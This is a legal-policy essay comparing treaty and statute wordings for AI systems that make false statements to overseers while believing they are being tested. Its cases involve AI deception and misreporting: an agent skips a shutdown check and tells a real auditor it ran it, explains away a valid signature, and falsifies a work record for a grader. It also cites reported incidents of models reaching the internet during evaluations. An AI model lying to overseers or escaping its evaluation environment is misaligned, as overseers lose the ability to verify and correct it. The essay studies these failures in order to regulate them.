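The United Nations' International Law Commission set out the general test for state responsibility in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The test does not generally require fault, so whether intention or carelessness matters depends on the obligation. A private company's conduct is not normally attributable to a state unless, for example, the state directs or controls that conduct or has given the company governmental powers.

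A state has less room to deny responsibility for an agent it uses itself. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* discusses a state's responsibility for using these systems wrongfully and for failing to ensure, when developing or buying them, that they comply with international law. If a defence ministry's agent lied to an inspector, the ministry could face questions about how it bought the agent as well as about the lie.

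When an agent belongs to a private developer, the state will more often be responsible for its own failure to supervise. An article on Just Security, a law and policy website, says that states arguably already have a duty of care over AI agents that companies develop or deploy in their territory. This duty of due diligence would require states to try to prevent or reduce harm abroad, including harm from malfunctions. A state that did so conscientiously would not be in breach merely because an agent lied.

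Existing treaties show that drafters can choose a stricter arrangement. Companies that explore the international seabed need a state to sponsor them. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state that took all necessary and appropriate measures to secure compliance is not liable for a breach by the company it sponsors. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, by contrast, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault and the object belongs to a private company.

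A treaty's verbs may not make clear whether its drafters meant to require success from states or only a serious effort. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would oblige each state to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligent AI within its borders, and "prevent" could mean either. Even "ensure" may not require success, because the seabed chamber read a duty to ensure that companies comply as a duty to make the best possible efforts. A drafter who wants states to answer for every false statement has to write that states are responsible whatever precautions they took.

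A belief defence would be especially awkward in a dispute between states. The accused state would defend itself by citing what a private company's AI agent had believed, and the other states would depend on records that the company held and the accused state could help to keep secret. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. A rule that depends on what a system believed about an inspector would be hard to verify in this way. Inspectors could more easily check whether a state requires developers to keep logs, punishes those that destroy them, and gives evaluators access to the models.

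Strict financial liability may also influence states less than it influences companies. Weil notes that sovereign immunity often shields governments from claims, and that officials usually respond more to political pressure than to costs. A treaty could therefore focus on what happens after a false statement. It could require the home state to hand over the record of the exchange, make the developer correct its agent's answer, and suspend any approval that relied on that answer, before the states agree on whether anyone was at fault.

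## Wordings between the two, tried on six cases

A drafter can compromise between strict and belief-sensitive wording by letting a system's belief count only for some purposes, or only when it meets a certain standard. The four illustrative clauses below all keep the opening sentence of the strict clause, which forbids false statements that reach a real overseer and could affect the overseer's decisions.

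### Belief counts only towards the penalty

> Such a statement is a breach whatever the system believed. In setting any penalty, the adjudicator must consider what the system believed and how careful the developer was.

This is how sport deals with doping. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) comes into force on 1 January 2027, according to Sport Integrity Australia. An athlete breaks its rules if a laboratory finds a banned substance in her sample. Nobody has to show that she took it on purpose, knew about it or was careless. If she gave the sample at a competition in an individual sport, she automatically loses her result there, along with any medal, points and prizes.

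A panel considers an athlete's fault when deciding how long to ban her. The default ban for an anabolic steroid is four years. It is reduced to two if she proves how the steroid got into her body and that she did not break the rule intentionally. She gets no ban if she proves that she could not have known or suspected she was taking it, even with "utmost caution".

That last standard is hard to meet. The Code's commentary gives the example of an athlete who took all due care but was sabotaged by a competitor. An athlete whose coach or spouse spiked her food does not meet the standard, because athletes are responsible for the people they trust with their food, though she may get a shorter ban. By the same reasoning, a developer could hardly claim to be faultless if one of its own engineers had given the agent a false instruction.

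This model appeals to overseers because they can correct the result without first arguing about fault. The auditor's approval of the release would lapse, just as the athlete loses the medal. A drafter could also copy the rule that a violation without fault does not count as a prior offence if the athlete breaks the rules again.

However, the Code does not impose strict liability for every offence. It defines tampering as "intentional conduct which subverts the Doping Control process", and its examples include giving the authorities falsified documents. The offence closest to deceiving an overseer therefore requires intent, as a supporter of belief-sensitive wording could fairly point out. One reply is that a tampering charge is an accusation of dishonesty, whereas a breach finding under the AI clause involves no accusation against the developer until the penalty stage.

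This wording's weakness is that it postpones the dispute about belief. Rigozzi, Haas and colleagues (2015), writing about an earlier edition of the Code, call fault a core issue in setting the length of a ban, but found that people seldom examined it in detail. Adjudicators with no experience of assessing AI systems' beliefs could easily do worse.

### A defence that the developer must prove

> Such a statement is not a breach if the developer proves that it resulted from a reasonable mistake by the system, either about the facts or about whether a real overseer would rely on the statement, and that the developer took all reasonable care to prevent such mistakes.

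This wording follows the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish. The company buried some freshwater springs and piled waste on top, to within twenty feet of a creek, which became polluted. A court convicted the company, and prosecutors charged the city as well. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial so that the city could try to prove it had been careful.

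The court recognised three kinds of offence. For true crimes, the prosecution must prove a guilty state of mind. For offences of "absolute liability", it need only prove the act. For the third kind, which falls between these two, the prosecution also need only prove the act, but the accused can avoid conviction by showing that it probably took all reasonable care or reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent. Canadian lawyers call this middle category "strict liability", whereas strict wording in a ban on deceiving overseers corresponds to their "absolute liability".

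A mistake is honest if the person really made it, and reasonable if a careful person in the same position might have made it too. The court discussed a speeding case, *R. v. Hickey*, in which a driver had relied on his speedometer and a police officer found that it was faulty. One of the judges in that case explained that an honest mistake can defeat a charge of a true crime even if it was unreasonable, as long as it raises a reasonable doubt. In the middle category, the accused must prove that the mistake was both honest and reasonable. (The driver lost in the end, because an appeal court held that speeding was an absolute liability offence.)

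Claude Mythos 5 took the year 2026 as proof that its surroundings were staged. Its mistake may have been honest, but it was hardly reasonable. If it had been answering an auditor, the belief-sensitive clause could have excused it, but this clause would not have.

In the Canadian cases, the accused usually both made the mistake and had the duty to take care, so the court let it rely on either ground. With AI, the system makes the mistake but the developer has the duty. If either ground were enough, a developer that forgot to delete a false instruction could argue that its agent had reasonably believed the instruction. The clause therefore requires both. The court's test for companies works well for the developer's part. Under that test, the company must have set up a proper system to prevent the offence and taken reasonable steps to make that system work. The standard is objective, as the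 court confirmed in a 2006 case quoted in the Criminal Law Notebook, so a developer could not rely on its own opinion that it had done enough.

The court also held that a city cannot "slough off responsibility by contracting out the work". By the same reasoning, a developer could not simply blame its testing partner. Anthropic similarly wrote that it was approaching the fixes after the 2026 intrusions as if it alone were responsible. It also listed precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet before the evaluations and monitoring the logs in real time. A developer with such a list would struggle to prove that it had taken all reasonable care if it were accused of a breach.

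But the weak point of the defence is that such a list is much easier to write afterwards. *The Due Diligence Defence*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, criticises the hindsight in recent Canadian decisions, because businesses must design their precautions against events they do not yet know about. AI developers have even less experience to draw on than a waste disposal company.

The court's reasoning also challenges the anti-doping model. Judges hear evidence of a defendant's care when they set the sentence, so the court thought they might as well hear it when deciding guilt. It also saw no evidence that absolute liability makes people more careful. The first point is less persuasive for a ban on deceiving overseers, because a finding of breach also establishes that an approval rested on a false answer. If a careful developer's defence succeeds, there is no breach on record, and the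 drafter needs another rule to reopen the approval.

### An exception for registered tests

> Such a statement is a breach whatever the system believed, unless the system made it in a test registered in advance and everyone who received the statement knew which facts the testers had invented.

California's exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception is the closest model in AI law, but it has no register. Sport offers a model for permission in advance. An athlete with a medical condition can use a banned substance if she has a therapeutic use exemption. Under WADA's rules, an athlete who has no exemption but proves that she met nearly all the medical criteria at the time gets a two-month ban instead of one lasting several years.

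A drafter could treat unregistered tests the same way. If the testers forgot to file an entry but can prove that the test was genuine and that every reader knew the staged facts, a small penalty for the missing entry would be enough. Without such a provision, they would be in the same legal position as a developer whose agent lied to a regulator.

The exception's weakness is that it doesn't cover mistaken beliefs. In a real audit, it gives the same result as strict wording, however good the system's reasons for thinking the audit was staged. It makes more sense as an addition to one of the other wordings than as an alternative.

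### A duty to act as if the overseer is real

> An AI system must answer as if a real overseer will rely on its answer, unless the evidence available to the system makes it nearly certain that none will. A false statement that reaches a real overseer is a breach unless the system had such evidence.

How certain "nearly certain" must be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let L be the loss from treating a real overseer as a test, and c the loss from treating a test as real. Let p be the probability that no real overseer will rely on the answer.

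If the system acts on its test belief, it causes the loss L only when the overseer is real, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If it acts as though the overseer is real, it pays c only when nobody is relying on the answer, so the expected cost is p × c. Acting on the test belief is therefore justified only if

(1 − p) × L < p × c.

Adding p × L to both sides gives L < p × (L + c), so p must be greater than L/(L + c).

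| Cost of misleading a real overseer | Probability needed to act on a test belief |
|---|---|
| Equal to the cost of taking a test for reality | 0.5 |
| 9 times that cost | 0.9 |
| 99 times that cost | 0.99 |
| 999 times that cost | 0.999 |

Suppose the agent that called the audit "probably staged" was 90% sure, and misleading a real auditor does 99 times as much harm as treating a staged audit as real. If c, the harm of treating a staged audit as real, is 1, a false answer has an expected harm of 0.1 × 99, or 9.9, and an honest answer 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. The agent should answer honestly, even though it would be right that the audit was staged nine times out of ten.

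US negligence law contains a similar calculation. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. For an AI system answering its overseers, the precaution is to answer honestly.

The formula is reliable only if the system's probabilities are calibrated, so that when it is 99% sure it is in a test, it is right 99 times out of 100. Suppose a system is 99% sure that each of 100 conversations is a test, but 10 of them are with real overseers. Acting on its belief every time would produce a loss of 10 × 99, or 990, while treating all 100 conversations as real would produce a loss of 90. Good calibration during testing is also weak evidence of good calibration after release, when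 real conversations are much more common.

The formula also assumes that a correct guess causes no loss and that 1,000 copies of a system making the same mistake on one day are no worse than 1,000 scattered mistakes. It allows the system only two options, but in practice the agent could ask the auditor to confirm who she is. In the example above, a conclusive check would be worth making if it caused a loss of less than 0.9. If the agent could easily have checked but lied without doing so, it should have no excuse.

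The drafter should choose L and c, because a system that set its own figures might rationalise a low threshold. For audits, c is usually close to zero, since an honest answer in a staged audit gives the testers what they wanted to know. The threshold is then close to 1, and the duty is almost as demanding as it would be under strict wording. In fiction and role play, c is higher, because a system that wrongly assumed the situation was real would spoil the exercise by repeatedly breaking off to tell the truth.

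The main weakness is that nobody can measure a system's probability well enough to tell 0.97 from 0.99. An adjudicator would have to rely on cruder signs, such as a doubt in the stated reasoning, contrary evidence or a check the system could have made but didn't. That would give developers a reason to train their systems not to write down doubts. The clause reduces this problem because it depends on how strong the evidence was rather than how confident the system sounded, but much of a system's evidence comes from its developer.

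### The six cases

In the first case, the agent skips the shutdown check and tells a real auditor that it ran the check. In the second, the developer's instructions also state, wrongly, that the audit is a simulation. In the third, the auditor's message carries the regulator's valid digital signature. The agent notices this, decides the signature must be part of the staging, and lies.

The fourth case is the agent that opened the wrong log file and honestly believed the check had run. In the fifth, an agent lies in a registered test that it mistakes for a real audit. In the sixth, an agent copies an answer during a real capability evaluation and writes in its work record that it derived the answer itself. It expects only an automated grader to read the record, but an evaluator relies on the grader's score.

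The table shows the result of applying each clause as written to a developer who, except where noted, took no special precautions. In the staged test, the test staff who read the lie count as overseers, as they would under a literal reading of the strict clause.

| Case | Strict | Belief-sensitive | Belief affects penalty only | Developer proves defence | Registered-test exception | Act as if real |
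|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real audit, "probably staged" | Breach | Excused if belief proved | Breach, perhaps a lower penalty | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Developer's prompt said it was a simulation | Breach | Excused | Breach, full penalty | Breach | Breach | Probably excused |
| Contrary evidence reasoned away | Breach | Excused if belief proved | Breach, full penalty | Breach | Breach | Breach |
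| Honest error about the log | Breach | Breach | Breach, low or no penalty if developer was careful | Excused if mistake was reasonable and developer was careful | Breach | Breach |
| Lie in a staged test taken for reality | Breach | Breach | Breach, full penalty | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| False record for an automated grader | Breach | Breach | Breach, full penalty | Breach | Breach | Breach |

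In the opening case, only the belief-sensitive clause could excuse the agent. Its mistake was not reasonable, because an artificial-looking message is a poor reason to give an auditor a false answer. It also thought the audit was only probably staged, which falls well short of near certainty. The agent's belief might lower the penalty, but not by much if the drafter borrows the anti-doping definition of intentional conduct, which covers an athlete who knew of a significant risk of breaking the rules and manifestly disregarded it. The agent would probably meet that definition, because it answered falsely while believing the audit might be real.

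In the case of the false prompt, the duty to act as if the overseer is real could let the developer that misled the agent escape liability. An instruction from the developer is strong evidence, and it might make the agent 99.5% sure that nobody will rely on its answer. The agent would then have met its duty. A drafter can fix this by telling the adjudicator to disregard false evidence that the developer supplied. The defence that the developer must prove doesn't need this fix, because the developer was careless even if the agent's mistake was reasonable.

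Of the six wordings, only the belief-sensitive clause protects the agent when it explains away the signature through bad reasoning. It is reasonable to expect better, because one of the three models in the 2026 intrusions stopped when it saw evidence that its target was real. Anthropic adds that even this model had already gone further than the company would have wanted.

Only the defence modelled on *Sault Ste. Marie* can excuse the honest error, because the other clauses depend on who was listening, not on whether the agent believed what it reported. This difference probably affects the most cases, because systems in ordinary use seldom say they believe they are being tested when they make false claims, though not all of those claims are honest errors.

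Only the registered-test exception gives a sensible result for the lie in the staged test, because under every other wording the lie counts against the developer that exposed it. A drafter should therefore add the exception to whichever other wording she chooses.

All six wordings prohibit the false record. The agent knew it was in a test, but under both the belief-sensitive clause and the duty to act as if the overseer is real, it also matters whether a real overseer would rely on the statement. An agent that falsifies a record to improve its score can hardly claim it thought nobody wanted the score. The registered-test exception does not apply either, because the testers neither invented the false record nor knew about it.

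Strict wording and the anti-doping model lead to the same breach findings in all six cases and differ only in the penalty. In four of the other five cases, exactly one wording gives a different result from the rest. The exception is the false prompt. If the drafter repairs the duty to act as if the overseer is real, only the belief-sensitive clause excuses that case too.

### Matching the wording to the consequence

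A breach finding can lead to several consequences, and a drafter can use a different wording for each.

For an incident report, strict wording with the registered-test exception works best, because the report has to arrive quickly and a developer can establish that its agent gave a false answer long before anyone knows why. Reporting also harms a blameless developer less than a fine would, especially if the report is confidential. The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and provides for anonymised annual summaries. The reporting system it requires covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. A drafter could add a line for any belief in the system's stated reasoning that it was being tested. Regulators would then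 learn how often systems mistake real overseers for tests, without having to decide whether the belief was sincere.

A fine should depend on the developer's fault. It is probably best to keep strict liability for the finding of breach and move the Canadian defence to the penalty stage, so that a developer avoids the fine by proving that it took all reasonable care. The auditor's approval would lapse either way. The system's beliefs would matter only as evidence of the developer's care. For the most dangerous subjects, such as shutdown, a drafter could replace reasonable care with the "utmost caution" that WADA demands of athletes. Few developers would meet that standard, but a developer that can't meet it generally shouldn't trust an agent with shutdown checks.

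A decision to halt deployment should depend on whether the system is likely to mislead an overseer again. The duty to act as if the overseer is real suits this decision, because testers can vary the evidence that an auditor is real and check compliance before anyone is harmed. A lie in a staged test would then count as a reason to halt even though it is not a breach. A halt also does not have to wait for a finding about what the system believed. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, before it had identified all three incidents.

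The threshold for halting a system can differ from the threshold for the system's own conduct. Halting a system that turns out to be safe is wasteful, so a regulator might tolerate a single false answer about a minor matter, but not an agent that lies about shutdown whenever an audit looks odd.

A finding against a state needs two steps. The first establishes that a system gave an international inspector a false answer. Strict wording suits this step because the parties then don't have to argue about what the system believed. The second step decides whether the state itself is responsible. Here a defence that the state must prove is fairer, because the state knows best what it required of its developers and how it enforced those requirements.

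The Supreme Court of Canada held that a municipality differs from a waste company's other customers because it can also control the work through its by-laws. A state can likewise pass laws that bind its developers, although the comparison is imperfect because the city had hired the company and a state often hasn't hired its developers. The court also quoted an English judge's warning against punishing people for the acts of others whom they can't reasonably be expected to control, which he called "pouncing on the most convenient victim". A state that legislated, inspected and punished violations should be able to avoid a finding that it broke the treaty.

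In an agreement between states, an accused state that kept its own register of tests could add a convenient entry after the event. For the registered-test exception to work, an international body should therefore hold the register, or at least the digital fingerprints of its entries. The states would also have to adopt the same clause and burden of proof. Sport has largely done this. WADA requires anti-doping bodies to copy certain articles without substantive change, and the sanctions in *Article 10*, from New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission, follow the World Anti-Doping Code almost word for word.
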